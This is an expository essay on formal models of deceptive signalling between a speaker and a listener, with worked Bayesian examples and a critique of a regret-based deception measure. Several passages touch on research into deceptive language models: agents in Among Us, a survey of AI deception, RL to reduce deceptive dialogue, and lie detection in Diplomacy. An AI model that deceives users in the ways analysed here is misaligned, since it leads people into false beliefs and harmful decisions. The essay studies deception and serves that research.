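# Formal Models of Deceptive Signalling Between Agents With Unequal Beliefs Over a Finite Horizon

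## The speaker, the listener and the model that joins them

Deceptive signalling is communication in which a party that knows more leads a party that knows less into a false belief or a poor decision. Formal models of it have two agents, a speaker and a listener. Their beliefs are unequal at the start because the speaker knows facts to which the listener can only assign probabilities. The speaker sends messages about these facts, and the listener revises its beliefs after each message and then acts. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists all use such models, often calling the agents "sender" and "receiver". The horizon is finite when rewards stop counting after a fixed time.

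Researchers do not agree on what should count as deception in such a model. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment in which language models play the game Among Us, lists falsifying a claim, hiding information and speaking in ways that invite a false belief as forms of deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by AI systems, regardless of intent, as a signal that leads the receiver to a false belief and then to an action that benefits the signaller. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) summarises work in decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards) that measures deception by the regret the listener incurs by listening. That regret depends entirely on what each side knows and what it assumes about the other, so the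 model has to be specified before deception can be measured this way.

### A seller and a buyer

*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example in which Sam is selling a house and can tell Luca about some of its features, such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Luca must decide whether to sign up for a showing, which would take time but not commit Luca to buying the house.

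*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, spells out the example. The house has five yes-or-no features. It has a garage and a basement, but it is not big, has no backyard and is not in a quiet neighbourhood. For each feature, the seller can tell the truth, lie or leave it out, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible messages at every turn, only one of which describes all five features truthfully.

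### Beliefs, policies and rewards

A *state* is a complete setting of the facts that determine what the listener's actions earn. Five yes-or-no features make 32 states, and the seller knows which one is actual. The buyer has a *belief*, a probability distribution over all 32. A single best guess would not be enough, because an agent has to take into account how uncertain it is. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) make this point in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, the standard exposition of the framework used below. Their example is a lost robot, which may do better to ask for directions than to drive on as if it were in its most probable location.

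Bayes' rule turns the belief before a message (the prior) into the belief after it (the posterior). For each state, the listener multiplies the prior probability by the probability that it would have received this message if that state were the actual one. It then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

posterior(state) ∝ P(message | state) × prior(state)

The middle term is the instrument's accuracy when the evidence comes from a thermometer, but it has to come from a model of the speaker when the evidence comes from a person. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, gives the example of a friend, Joe, who checks the weather in Palo Alto and reports 45 degrees Fahrenheit to someone who expected about 60. How far the hearer should revise that estimate depends on whether Joe's weather app is set to Chicago, which would make him misinformed, and on whether he is a prankster,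 which would make him insincere. In the house sale, the seller observes the state, so the listener only has to judge the seller's sincerity. That judgement takes the form of the *listener's model of the speaker*, which is the policy that the listener assumes the speaker follows.

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent knows or believes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A *reward* is the number an agent earns by taking an action in a state. Rewards add up over the steps of an interaction, and the *horizon* is the last time step T included in the total. Kaelbling and her co-authors find finite horizons somewhat inconvenient because one rarely knows the right number of steps. They also note that the best policy under a finite horizon generally changes with the time left, since an agent on the last step has no later rewards to consider.

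These pieces fit together in a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In an MDP the agent always sees the state. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent instead receives an observation and acts on its belief about the state. An observation function gives the probability of each observation in each state. Kaelbling and her co-authors stress that a properly computed belief contains everything in the agent's past actions and observations that bears on the current state. This makes a conversation much easier to model, because one distribution can stand in for the whole transcript.

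### The communication POMDP

Abdulhai and colleagues build their *communication POMDP* around the speaker, who knows the state of the world and chooses what to say about it. The listener cannot see that state, but the problem is partially observable because the speaker cannot see what is in the listener's mind.

The speaker's state therefore has three parts, which are the state of the world (such as the features of the house), the listener's current belief about the world, and the policy that the listener ascribes to the speaker. All three are necessary because the effect of the same words depends on whether the buyer already thinks the street is quiet and whether the buyer thinks sellers are liars.

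The speaker's actions are messages. The transition function gives the probabilities of what follows a message. These probabilities depend on the listener's model of the speaker, which determines how the listener's belief changes. According to Gmytrasiewicz, a message differs from other actions because it changes only beliefs, not the physical world, and it has value because beliefs guide later physical actions. In his framework too, a message is an action for the sender and an observation for the receiver.

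The speaker's reward depends on the listener's response. For example, a seller who says "the street is quiet" gains only if the buyer then books a visit. In the model, this reward can reflect any motive, including motives that could make deception advantageous.

The speaker's observations are the listener's actions. The observation function is deterministic because the listener's policy picks one action for each belief. But many beliefs lead to the same action. If a buyer declines to visit a house, the seller learns that the buyer expects too little from the visit, but not whether the buyer was nearly persuaded or thinks the house is a ruin.

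The listener knows neither the state of the world nor the speaker's true policy, and the definition does not require its model of the speaker to be correct. The speaker knows the state of the world but, in general, knows neither the listener's belief nor the policy that the listener ascribes to it. Only the speaker plans ahead. The listener in this model takes whichever action has the highest expected reward under its current belief, and does not act to gather information as a full POMDP agent would.

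To make the problem manageable, Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the speaker may assume a simple listener who does not suspect deception. They argue that even when this assumption is wrong, it may support reasonable inferences about what would deceive such a person. The 2025 paper formalises this with a *naive listener*, who takes each stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small fixed number, whatever the speaker stands to gain. The speaker has access to this listener's policy. If it also knows the listener's prior, it can calculate every belief the listener will come to hold, and the partially observable problem becomes an ordinary MDP.

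That is a strong simplification. Gmytrasiewicz's framework is more symmetrical because each agent plans, and each may hold a model of the other that contains a model of itself, and so on to a finite depth. At the lowest level, a literal listener models nobody and blends the message into its belief. Most of the difficulty with suspicious listeners arises at the higher levels.

### A house to let

As a smaller example, a landlord lets a house by the month and knows whether it is sound or faulty. Renting earns the tenant +10 a month if the house is sound and −10 if it is faulty; not renting earns 0. The tenant's prior probability for "sound" is 0.4. The tenant is a naive listener with ε = 0.1, and so takes a stated fact to be true with probability 0.9. The landlord earns the same rent in either state, and nothing if the house stands empty.

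Before receiving any message, the tenant expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2 a month from renting. Not renting earns 0, so the tenant doesn't rent. Renting becomes worthwhile only when the tenant's probability of "sound" exceeds 0.5.

Now suppose the house is faulty and the landlord says "it is sound". The tenant reasons that a landlord with a sound house would make this statement with probability 0.9, and a landlord with a faulty one with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule gives

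P(sound | "it is sound") = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.857

The expected reward from renting rises from −2 to 0.857 × 10 − 0.143 × 10 ≈ +7.1, so the tenant rents. The landlord observes this and collects the rent, while the tenant earns −10 for the month. One full step of the model consists of the message, the posterior, the action and both rewards, in that order.

The tenant correctly calculated 0.857 from the prior and the 0.9, but the 0.9 is an assumption about the landlord. If this landlord would call any house sound, the statement carries no information, and a tenant who knew that would have stayed at 0.4. The result also depends on how the tenant updates on messages. Gmytrasiewicz proposes, as one simple option for his literal listener, a weighted average of the prior and the message. With a weight of 0.9 on the message, the tenant would arrive at 0.1 × 0.4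 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.94 and so be more credulous than the Bayesian tenant with the same 0.9.

The landlord is tempted because the landlord's reward depends only on the action, while the tenant's also depends on the state. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic model of a privately informed sender who communicates in an imperfect language, has the same kind of conflict, since the sender benefits when the receiver's belief is higher, whether or not it matches the truth.

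The table lists every combination of state and message. It adds one assumption, that the naive tenant infers nothing from silence, so the tenant's belief stays at 0.4 when the landlord says nothing.

| State | Message | Tenant's probability for "sound" | Tenant's action | Tenant's reward for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "It is sound" | 0.857 | Rents | +10 |
| Sound | None | 0.4 | Stays away | 0 |
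| Sound | "It is faulty" | 0.069 | Stays away | 0 |
| Faulty | "It is sound" | 0.857 | Rents | −10 |
| Faulty | None | 0.4 | Stays away | 0 |
| Faulty | "It is faulty" | 0.069 | Stays away | 0 |

### False statements, false beliefs and bad outcomes

A statement is false when it contradicts the actual state. A belief is inaccurate to the degree that it gives the actual state a low probability. An outcome is bad when the listener's action earns less in the actual state than another available action would have.

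When the landlord calls a faulty house sound, all three occur together, so people rarely distinguish them. In other cases in the table, only some of them occur. A landlord who calls a sound house faulty makes a false statement and worsens the tenant's belief, but the tenant would have stayed away anyway and still earns 0. A landlord who says nothing about a sound house makes no false statement and leaves the tenant's belief unchanged, but the tenant misses out on 10 a month.

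Other writers distinguish words from beliefs in different ways. *Truth and Deception* models falsity, which depends on the language, separately from deception, which depends on the beliefs that a message induces. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* replaces "causing a false belief" with making the receiver's probabilities worse, as measured by the logarithm of the probability that the receiver assigns to the true state.

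Abdulhai and colleagues say that much of the existing work in machine learning defines deception as making false statements. They give four reasons why this definition is not enough.

Some omission is unavoidable, because a seller cannot mention everything and a buyer cannot ask about everything. If every omission counted as deception, every seller would be deceptive. But counting only falsehoods would miss the seller in the 2025 paper who, when the buyer asks whether the area is quiet, replies that the best bakery in town is five minutes away.

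True statements can also mislead. In an example from the 2025 paper, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer needs many bedrooms, assumes that a house with many bathrooms also has many bedrooms, and goes to view one that does not. The buyer is misled because they believe the two features are correlated. The paper claims that if the features are independent and the buyer believes the seller on average, more correct information always increases the buyer's expected reward.

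That last claim seems too generous to sellers, because selective truth can do harm even when the features of a house are uncorrelated. Suppose a visit is worth +10 to the buyer if the street is quiet and −10 if it is noisy, plus a further +4 if there is a garage and −4 if there isn't. The buyer gives "quiet" a probability of 0.5 and "garage" 0.4, independently, so she expects −0.8 from a visit and stays at home. The street is in fact noisy and the house does have a garage. The seller mentions only the garage. A naive buyer with ε = 0.1 now gives "garage" a probability of 0.857, expects about +2.9, makes the visit and loses 6. Correct information should help on average, over all the houses the buyer thinks possible, provided that the choice of topic does not depend on the house. But the seller knows which house it is and picks the topic accordingly.

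A false statement can bring a listener closer to the truth. The 2025 paper describes a seller who falsely says that a small house with many bedrooms is big. The buyer correctly infers that the house probably has many bedrooms, which is what the buyer cares about most. This cannot happen in the rental example, where there is one fact with two possible values and a naive tenant, so a false statement always moves the tenant's belief away from the truth. For a false statement to help, the model must include several connected features, a quantity that the speaker can exaggerate, or a listener who discounts what it hears.

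The fourth reason is that a statement further from the truth may lead the listener to act in a way that better serves the listener's own goals. In one scenario from the 2025 paper, a nutritionist might resort to white lies with a patient who resists changing habits. Regular exercise does raise energy levels in that scenario. If a modest, accurate account of the benefit leaves the patient inactive and an inflated one gets the patient to exercise, the inflated account produces the better result.

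The four reasons are not equally strong. Omission and misleading truths should trouble almost anyone who wants to identify deception by checking statements against facts, because that check misses conduct most people would call deceptive. In the other two cases, the check finds a falsehood, but the authors doubt that this should settle whether there was deception. The nutritionist example will not persuade someone who thinks that knowingly telling a patient something untrue is always deception, however good the result. Only someone who already thinks that deception depends on what a message does to the listener would accept the example as an objection.

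## The difference in expected reward as a measure of deception

Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) judge a speaker by how its messages affect the listener. They compare the total reward the listener earns while acting on beliefs the speaker has influenced with the total it would earn by acting on its prior throughout.

### The formula

In slightly simplified notation, they define

Regret(s, π_L, π_S) = Σₜ₌₀ᵀ E[r_L(s, aₜ) | mₜ ∼ π_S, aₜ ∼ π_L(bₜ)] − Σₜ₌₀ᵀ E[r_L(s, aₜ) | aₜ ∼ π_L(b₀)]

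The sign ∼ means "comes from", and the conditions after each bar give the source of the messages and actions.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the rental example |
|---|---|---|
| s | The actual state | The house is faulty |
| π_S | The speaker's policy | Call any house sound |
| π_L | The listener's policy | Rent if the probability of "sound" exceeds 0.5 |
| mₜ | The speaker's message at step t | "It is sound" |
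| b₀ | The listener's prior | 0.4 for "sound" |
| bₜ | The listener's belief at step t, after the speaker's messages | 0.857 for "sound" |
| aₜ | The listener's action at step t | Rent or stay away |
| r_L(s, aₜ) | What that action earns the listener in the actual state | −10 for renting, 0 for staying away |
| Σ, T | The sum over all steps up to the horizon T | The total over the months of the let |
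| E | The average over the messages and actions that the policies can produce | Needed only if someone acts at random |

The expected reward is an average over the speaker's possible messages and any randomness in the listener's choices, but not over the states that the listener thinks possible. After the landlord's lie, the tenant expects to gain about 7.1 a month, but the formula does not use that figure. It counts renting as −10 because the house is faulty. If the landlord tossed a coin, lied on heads and kept quiet on tails, the average would be −5 a month.

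The second sum uses the prior b₀ at every step, so the hypothetical listener who never meets the speaker also learns nothing from anyone else. Other baselines can change whether the speaker counts as deceptive. The two terms for t = 0 cancel because both use the prior, so the speaker's influence counts only from step 1 onwards.

### Which term comes first

Abdulhai and colleagues call the speaker deceptive if the regret is positive, meaning that the listener would have done better not to interact with the speaker. They call the speaker altruistic if the regret is negative and neutral if it is zero.

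The published equation doesn't fit those words. It is "with the speaker" minus "without the speaker", so a listener whom the speaker has harmed gets a negative number. The landlord's lie costs the tenant 10 a month, so it scores −10 and would count as altruistic. The two terms are most likely in the wrong order, since the surrounding sentences all imply the reverse. A programmer who penalised positive values of the published equation would be training the speaker to harm the listener.

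The *listener's loss* is the difference taken the other way round:

listener's loss = expected total reward without the speaker − expected total reward with the speaker

A positive loss is now labelled "deceptive", a negative loss "altruistic" and a zero loss "neutral", as the authors intended. The labels describe only effects, so a landlord who truthfully says a house is sound, purely to collect the rent, counts as altruistic because the statement makes the tenant 10 a month better off.

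### Regret in learning theory

"Regret" already had a settled meaning. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, describe it as a comparison between the value of what an agent does with the information it has at the time and the value of the optimal decision under full information. Learning theorists use regret to measure how much an algorithm lost by not knowing the best available policy from the start. An agent can at most match the best policy, so in the usual convention this regret is never negative.

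Abdulhai and colleagues compare the listener with an uninformed version of itself, which may do better or worse. The two ideas are closely related all the same:

listener's loss = regret with the speaker − regret without the speaker

Both regrets on the right-hand side are measured against the same best policy, so its reward cancels. Suppose the house is sound and the landlord says nothing. The tenant, with a belief of 0.4, stays away and misses 10 a month. The regret is 10, but the loss is 0, because the tenant would have missed the same 10 without the landlord. The subtraction removes the reward the listener would have lost through ignorance anyway. That seems right for a measure of what the speaker did, though "regret" is then a poor name for it.

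*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their 2024 paper, stays closer to the older meaning. It compares what a deceived agent does with what it would do if it could see through the bluff. It also puts the deceived agent's reward first in the subtraction, so harm gives a negative number, but the text agrees with the equation.

In their 2025 paper, Abdulhai and colleagues use "deceptive regret" for a measure that does not include rewards, and they attribute it to the 2024 paper. It is the average size of the change in the listener's beliefs per utterance. A lie about a faulty house and the truth about a sound one both move the tenant's belief from 0.4 to 0.857, so both score 0.457. The tenant's loss, however, is +10 a month for the lie and −10 for the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that this version measures how far beliefs move, not whether they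 move towards the truth.

### Six months in a faulty house

Suppose the landlord of the faulty house calls it sound, and the tenant then decides each month for six months whether to rent it. For simplicity, the example assumes that the tenant learns nothing from living there. This is unrealistic, but learning depends on the horizon and complicates the calculation. If the landlord lies, the tenant rents for all six months and earns 6 × (−10) = −60. Without the lie, the tenant stays away and earns 0. The listener's loss is 0 − (−60) = 60, so the landlord counts as deceptive.

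If the tenant's prior for "sound" is 0.6 instead, the tenant expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2 a month from renting before hearing anything, and rents. The lie raises the probability to 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.931, and the tenant still rents. The total is −60 with or without the lie, so the loss is 0 and the same lie counts as neutral. An honest warning would have lowered the probability to 0.143 and saved the tenant 60, but a comparison with the prior does not include that saving.

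Task reward depends on the state and the action. A belief affects it only through the action it leads to, so a message that changes no action doesn't change the total reward, however misleading it is. Changing the action also makes no difference if both actions earn the same reward in the actual state. With two actions, the tenant's beliefs fall into two regions, above and below 0.5. The lie lowers the reward only if it raises the tenant's belief from below 0.5 to above it, which happens for priors between 0.1 and 0.5. A more pessimistic tenant stays away despite the lie, and a more optimistic one would have rented without it.

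The verdict therefore depends heavily on which actions the analyst lists. Suppose the tenant can also pay 5 for a survey that reveals any fault, and then rent for the six months only if the house passes. The analyst can treat this as one more action, worth 60 − 5 = 55 if the house is sound and −5 if it is faulty. The tenant picks the option with the highest expected total.

| Prior for "sound" | Probability after the lie | Loss over six months, no survey on offer | Loss over six months, survey on offer |
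|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.321 | 0 (stays away either way) | 5 (the lie leads the tenant to pay for a survey) |
| 0.4 | 0.857 | 60 (the lie leads the tenant to rent) | 0 (orders a survey either way) |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0 (rents either way) | 55 (the lie leads the tenant to skip the survey) |

Including the survey as an option changes the conclusion in every row. At 0.4, the survey protects the tenant completely. At 0.6, the lie that had seemed to have no effect has a large one, because it makes the tenant careless. False reassurance often works this way in real life, and an analyst who lists only "rent" and "stay away" as the tenant's options will miss it.

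The measure can count a lie as neutral, though not everyone would call this a fault. Alon and colleagues require a change in behaviour for deception: a false belief must "tip the scales" and lead the victim to do something that is worse for it and better for the deceiver. By contrast, *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* defines deception by the observer's beliefs and does not require the observer to have a reward function. Which approach is better depends on the purpose. When compensating a tenant, it is fair to treat a lie that changed nothing as having caused no loss. But this is a poor guide to whether a landlord can be trusted, since a landlord who lies to every applicant will look neutral whenever the applicants happen to be optimists.

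### White lies and misleading truths

Abdulhai and colleagues concede that it may seem strange to equate deception with lower rewards for the listener, but they argue that the framework can capture many of the intricacies of deception, including white lies and true but misleading statements, if the analyst chooses the reward function carefully. They give two examples of reward functions, one based on task reward, which is meant to cover everything the listener cares about, and one based on the accuracy of the listener's beliefs.

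Someone gives a dull talk, suspects it was dull, and asks a colleague how it went. The colleague tells a white lie and says it was excellent.

- If the talk is over and nothing depends on the answer, the task reward is the same either way and the lie is neutral.
- If task reward includes the listener's mood, and the praise improves it by 2, the loss is −2 and the lie is altruistic.
- If the listener is to repeat the talk to a client, would otherwise have rewritten it, and would have gained 5 by doing so, the loss is 5 and the lie is deceptive.
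- If the reward is the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, the lie is deceptive whether or not there is a client.

The first three verdicts are sensible. Most people think worse of flattery when something depends on it, and the formula explains why. It also distinguishes the white lie from the landlord's lie without appealing to the speaker's motives.

The buyer who hears about the garage of a house on a noisy street is an example of someone misled by the truth. Everything she hears is true, but it leads her to make a visit that lowers her task reward by 6 compared with staying at home. The seller is therefore deceptive under task reward. If the reward is accuracy, the seller is altruistic, because the buyer's beliefs are more accurate than before. There is a garage, her probability for it has risen from 0.4 to 0.857, and her belief about the street has not changed.

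An analyst must therefore measure accuracy to count the harmless white lie as deceptive, and task reward to count the seller as deceptive. With a weighted sum of the two, the analyst can count both as deceptive, and Abdulhai and colleagues fitted such a sum to human ratings.

One objection is that the analyst can now choose the verdict by choosing the reward. The formalism is presented as a basis for designing algorithms, like the Markov decision process, which also leaves the reward open, but I don't think this comparison does much to answer the objection.

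Someone who picks a reward for a Markov decision process can check it by seeing whether the resulting policy behaves well. Here the reward yields only a judgement about whether a speaker is deceptive, with nothing further to check it against. If choosing the reward "carefully" means choosing it so that these judgements match intuition, then intuition determines what counts as deception, rather than the difference in expected reward.

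A better defence is that the analyst isn't free to pick any task reward, because the listener's policy is supposed to maximise it. The tenant stays away when they assign a probability of 0.4 to the house being sound, and rents when they assign 0.857. If the tenant is maximising expected reward, renting must give a higher reward than staying away when the house is sound, and a lower one when it is faulty. The tenant's choices therefore establish that the lie did harm, and the analyst can adjust only the amount.

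This defence is weaker when there is more than one feature. Suppose a second buyer also wants a quiet street and a garage but minds noise less. A visit is worth +3 to her if the street is quiet and −3 if it is noisy, plus 4 if there is a garage and minus 4 if there isn't. She has the same beliefs as the first buyer, so she also expects −0.8 at the start and stays at home. After hearing of the garage, she also expects about +2.9 and makes the visit. The street is noisy, so the visit earns her −3 + 4 = +1. The seller has deceived the first buyer but helped the second, even though both heard the same words about the same house, held the same beliefs and acted the same way.

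That difference is real, since the two buyers want different things. An analyst could tell them apart by observing what each does once she knows that the street is noisy and the house has a garage. The flexibility is therefore a strength when there is independent evidence of what the listener wants and the analyst fixes the reward before looking at the message. Without such evidence, the objection stands. It is stronger when the reward is accuracy, because a buyer deciding whether to visit a house is not trying to maximise the accuracy of her beliefs, and the analyst can't infer from her choices how much weight accuracy deserves.

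### What an analyst has to know

Computing the listener's loss takes a good deal of information:

- the actual state, which in the model only the speaker knows
- the listener's prior, and its model of the speaker, which together determine its later beliefs
- the listener's policy and reward function
- the speaker's policy, or at least a record of what it said
- the horizon

In a simulation, the programmer has set all of these. Outside a simulation, an analyst may be able to observe what the listener earned after hearing the speaker, but not what the same listener would have earned otherwise. A researcher with many similar tenants could let the landlord speak to a random half of them and compare the average earnings of the two groups. That would estimate the average loss, but the estimate would be close to zero if the landlord helped some tenants and harmed others equally.

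Alon and colleagues note that a victim cannot compute the reward it would have earned by seeing through the bluff. They instead subtract the reward the victim expected under its manipulated belief from the reward it received. In the rental example, this gives −10 − 7.1 = −17.1 a month, although the true loss is 10. It also gives −12 for a tenant with a prior of 0.6 who rents the faulty house even though the landlord has said nothing, because that tenant expected +2. Alon and colleagues avoid this second problem by assuming that misplaced beliefs come only from deception and never from a mistaken prior, but few real tenants satisfy that assumption.

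The listener's beliefs are no easier to observe. In the 2025 paper, Abdulhai and colleagues use a separate language model to estimate them from the dialogue so far and the listener's private information. Any error in these estimates carries over into the score.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, computed reward differences for conversations between people. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The rewards came from Cicero, an AI agent that plays the game at a human level and has a learned *value function*, which estimates a player's future rewards from the position and everyone's moves. When one player proposes a joint plan to another, the researchers calculate three quantities:

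- *Bait* is what the recipient gains by joining the plan instead of following its own, if the proposer keeps the promise.
- *Switch* is what the recipient loses, having joined the plan, if the proposer breaks the promise.
- *Edge* is what a proposer who is following a different plan gains if the recipient goes along with the proposal.

The recipient's loss would be its reward when both players follow their own plans, minus its reward when it joins and the proposer breaks the promise. None of these is quite that difference, but the same value function could give both rewards.

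Wongkamjan and colleagues fed the three quantities and the text of each message to a classifier. They tested it on 1,000 messages from games in which the players had marked their own lies. It caught 19 of the 80 lies (a recall of 0.238) with one false alarm (a precision of 0.950). A language model that judged the messages directly caught more than half of the lies, but fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies. The classifier's high precision is based on only 20 flagged messages, and it fell to 0.727 on a second, larger collection of games, where human reviewers checked the flagged messages. Because the classifier also used the text, it is hard to say how much the reward differences contributed.

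Of the 61 lies the classifier missed, 41 contained no proposal that the researchers' software could turn into moves, so the calculation had no actions to value. Correcting the software's reading of the other 20 by hand raised recall only to 0.300. The only false alarm was a message from Germany to Russia. Germany kept its promise even though it stood to gain in the short term by betraying Russia.

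## Compared with what: the choice of baseline

The verdict on a message often depends on which baseline the analyst picks. For a tenant with a prior of 0.6, the landlord's lie about the faulty house causes a loss of 0 if the baseline is acting on the prior, as Abdulhai and colleagues propose, and a loss of 60 if it is an honest warning. "Without the speaker's influence" could mean that the speaker is absent, sends a different message, tells the whole truth, or stays silent while the listener wonders why.

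### Three parts and one fault

A machine has stopped because one of its three parts is faulty. The owner thinks each part is equally likely to be the faulty one and can replace only one. She earns 1 if she picks the right part and 0 otherwise. A mechanic knows that the fault is in part 1, but says only "it isn't part 3". The owner believes whatever he tells her, so she tosses a coin to choose between parts 1 and 2, and her chance of success is 1/2.

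| Baseline | Owner's chance of success in the baseline | Owner's loss from the hint | Verdict on the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner acts on her prior | 1/3 | −1/6 | Altruistic |
| The mechanic says "it isn't part 2" | 1/2 | 0 | Neutral |
| The mechanic says "it's part 2" | 0 | −1/2 | Altruistic |
| The mechanic says "it's part 1" | 1 | 1/2 | Deceptive |
| The mechanic says nothing, which the owner expects only if part 1 is at fault | 1 | 1/2 | Deceptive |

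The third row shows that the analyst can't use just any alternative message as the baseline, because almost any message looks helpful compared with a lie. The obvious choice is the available message that would have helped the listener most. Here that is the whole truth, but only because the owner believes the mechanic. If she suspected him of blaming part 1 whenever he wanted an expensive job, she might learn nothing from "it's part 1".

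A listener who has been told the whole truth is a different baseline from one who knows it. The second is the full-information baseline of learning theory. The loss is never negative under that baseline, or when the baseline is the best available message, so in both cases a speaker can be rated "neutral" at best and never "altruistic".

Alon and colleagues compare the victim with an agent that can see through the bluff. They define this agent by how many levels of reasoning about others it can manage. If a speaker at level k deceives a listener at level k − 1, the baseline is the decision of an agent at level k + 1. Such an agent understands the speaker but need not know the state. A tenant who realises that the landlord would call any house sound returns to the prior belief, so in that example this baseline and the prior give the same result.

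### Silence

In the earlier rental examples the tenant inferred nothing from silence, so a silent landlord and an absent one came to the same thing. Real tenants may be less obliging. Suppose that three in four landlords with a sound house have an inspector's certificate, that they always show it, and that nobody can forge one. A tenant with a prior of 0.6 who sees no certificate should conclude

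P(sound | no certificate) = (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 0.273

and stay away. If every landlord with a sound house had a certificate, the probability would fall to 0.

This makes silence an awkward baseline, because its effect depends on what the listener thinks silent speakers are hiding. Silence is also a message, so it has to be classified like any other. If the prior is the baseline, a landlord who says nothing about a faulty house saves this tenant 10 a month and counts as altruistic, even though the landlord was hoping the tenant wouldn't notice the fault.

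### Sobel's definitions

Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), a draft of an article published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020, gives the most developed alternative to the prior as a baseline. It distinguishes what a message means, what it leads the listener to believe, and what the listener then earns. Sobel assumes a common language in which the accepted meaning of each message is that the state belongs to a particular set.

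- A message is a *lie* if the actual state is not among those it names. It is the *whole truth* if it names the actual state and no other.
- A message m is *deceptive* if the speaker could have sent another message n such that belief after m = p × belief after n + (1 − p) × ρ. Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, ρ is a belief that gives the actual state probability 0, and the belief after n gives it more than 0.
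- A message m is *strongly deceptive* if the speaker could have sent a message n that leads to a different belief, such that belief after n = p × belief after m + (1 − p) × certainty of the actual state, again with p at least 0 and less than 1.
- A *damaging message* leads the listener to an action that earns less in the actual state than the action some other message would have led to.

A deceptive message m leaves the listener with a mixture of two beliefs, the one it would have held after another message n that the sender could have sent, and one that gives the true state zero probability. Sobel proves that this is equivalent to the odds of the true state being no higher after m than after n against every other state, and lower against at least one.

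The mechanic's hint gives the owner the belief (1/2, 1/2, 0) over the three parts. "It's part 1" would have given her (1, 0, 0). Since

(1/2, 1/2, 0) = 1/2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1/2 × (0, 1, 0)

the hint is deceptive. It is strongly deceptive as well, with p = 0, because the alternative would have made her certain of the truth. It is also damaging, because it halves her chance of success. Yet the hint is true, and it raised that chance from the 1/3 she started with.

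Now suppose that the mechanic has to fill in a form on which he can rule out one part or leave everything blank. "Not part 3" is no longer deceptive. Ruling out part 2 instead would have improved the odds of part 1 against part 2 but worsened them against part 3, and a blank form would have been worse. The blank form, on the other hand, is deceptive, if the owner infers nothing from it:

(1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = 2/3 × (1/2, 1/2, 0) + 1/3 × (0, 0, 1)

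It isn't strongly deceptive, though, because no mixture of the prior with certainty about part 1 rules out part 3 while leaving part 2 possible. Under Sobel's definition, silence may or may not be deceptive. If silence leaves the listener at its prior, it is deceptive whenever the speaker could have brought the listener closer to the truth.

It is also possible to lie without deceiving. A referee who inflates every recommendation lies, but doesn't deceive a reader who knows how far to discount it. A modest, accurate letter could mislead that reader. *Deception Aversion* (Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo, 2025) reports a laboratory game designed to distinguish an aversion to deceiving from an aversion to lying. Many subjects lied to avoid deceiving the other player, and 30% of subjects were deception-averse according to the paper's model.

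### When deception does damage

Sobel defines deception without reference to the listener's payoff. He finds that whether a deceptive message must also be damaging depends on the decision the listener faces.

Proposition 6 covers a listener who has exactly one right action in each state, like the owner choosing a part. The right action earns a positive amount, which may differ between states, and every other action earns 0. If a message is deceptive, this listener would have done at least as well after some other message. If a message isn't deceptive, then for some choice of these amounts the listener does strictly better after it than after any other message.

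This is because such a listener multiplies each state's probability by its stakes and backs the state with the highest product. After a deceptive message, the true state's odds against every rival are no better than they would have been after the alternative. So, ties aside, a listener who backs the true state after the deceptive message would also have backed it after the alternative. When a message isn't deceptive, the true state has better odds against at least one rival than it would after any given alternative. Raising the stakes on each rival until its product is just below the true state's would then make the listener back a rival after any of the alternatives.

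Proposition 7 allows any payoffs but sets a stricter condition on the message. The message must be strongly deceptive, and no action can be best both after it and after the alternative. Sobel calls such a message "influentially deceptive". If the listener responds optimally to its beliefs, an influentially deceptive message is always damaging. Conversely, a message that is damaging whatever the listener's payoffs must be influentially deceptive.

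Moving from the strongly deceptive message to the alternative raises the probability the listener assigns to the true state and leaves the relative probabilities of the other states unchanged. If this shift alone makes the listener change action, the new action must earn more in the true state than the old one. If the new action were attractive only because of the other states, the listener would already have preferred it when those states were given more probability.

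Proposition 7's condition on best actions isn't met in the mechanic example, because replacing part 1 is still one of the owner's two best actions after his hint. The damage comes from the coin she tosses to choose between them. If part 2 is very slightly cheaper to replace, she replaces it without tossing a coin. The hint is then influentially deceptive, and she loses the whole reward compared with hearing the truth. Measured against the prior, however, her loss is 0, since she would have replaced part 2 without the hint.

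The owner can still end up worse off if her beliefs move closer to the truth in one respect but not straight towards it. Suppose she is considering a chemical treatment that earns 2 if the fault is in part 1 or part 3 and −3 if it is in part 2. On her prior she expects (2 − 3 + 2)/3 = 1/3 and goes ahead. After "it isn't part 3" she expects (2 − 3)/2 = −1/2 and does nothing. The fault is in part 1, so a true and informative statement has left her 2 worse off. If the mechanic could do nothing except fill in the form, the hint is damaging but not deceptive. The buyer who visited a house on a noisy street because it had a garage was in a similar position.

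This example also reverses the earlier disagreement. The hint now counts as deceptive when compared with the prior, but not when Sobel's test is applied to the form, so neither baseline is always the stricter one.

### Two objections to the prior

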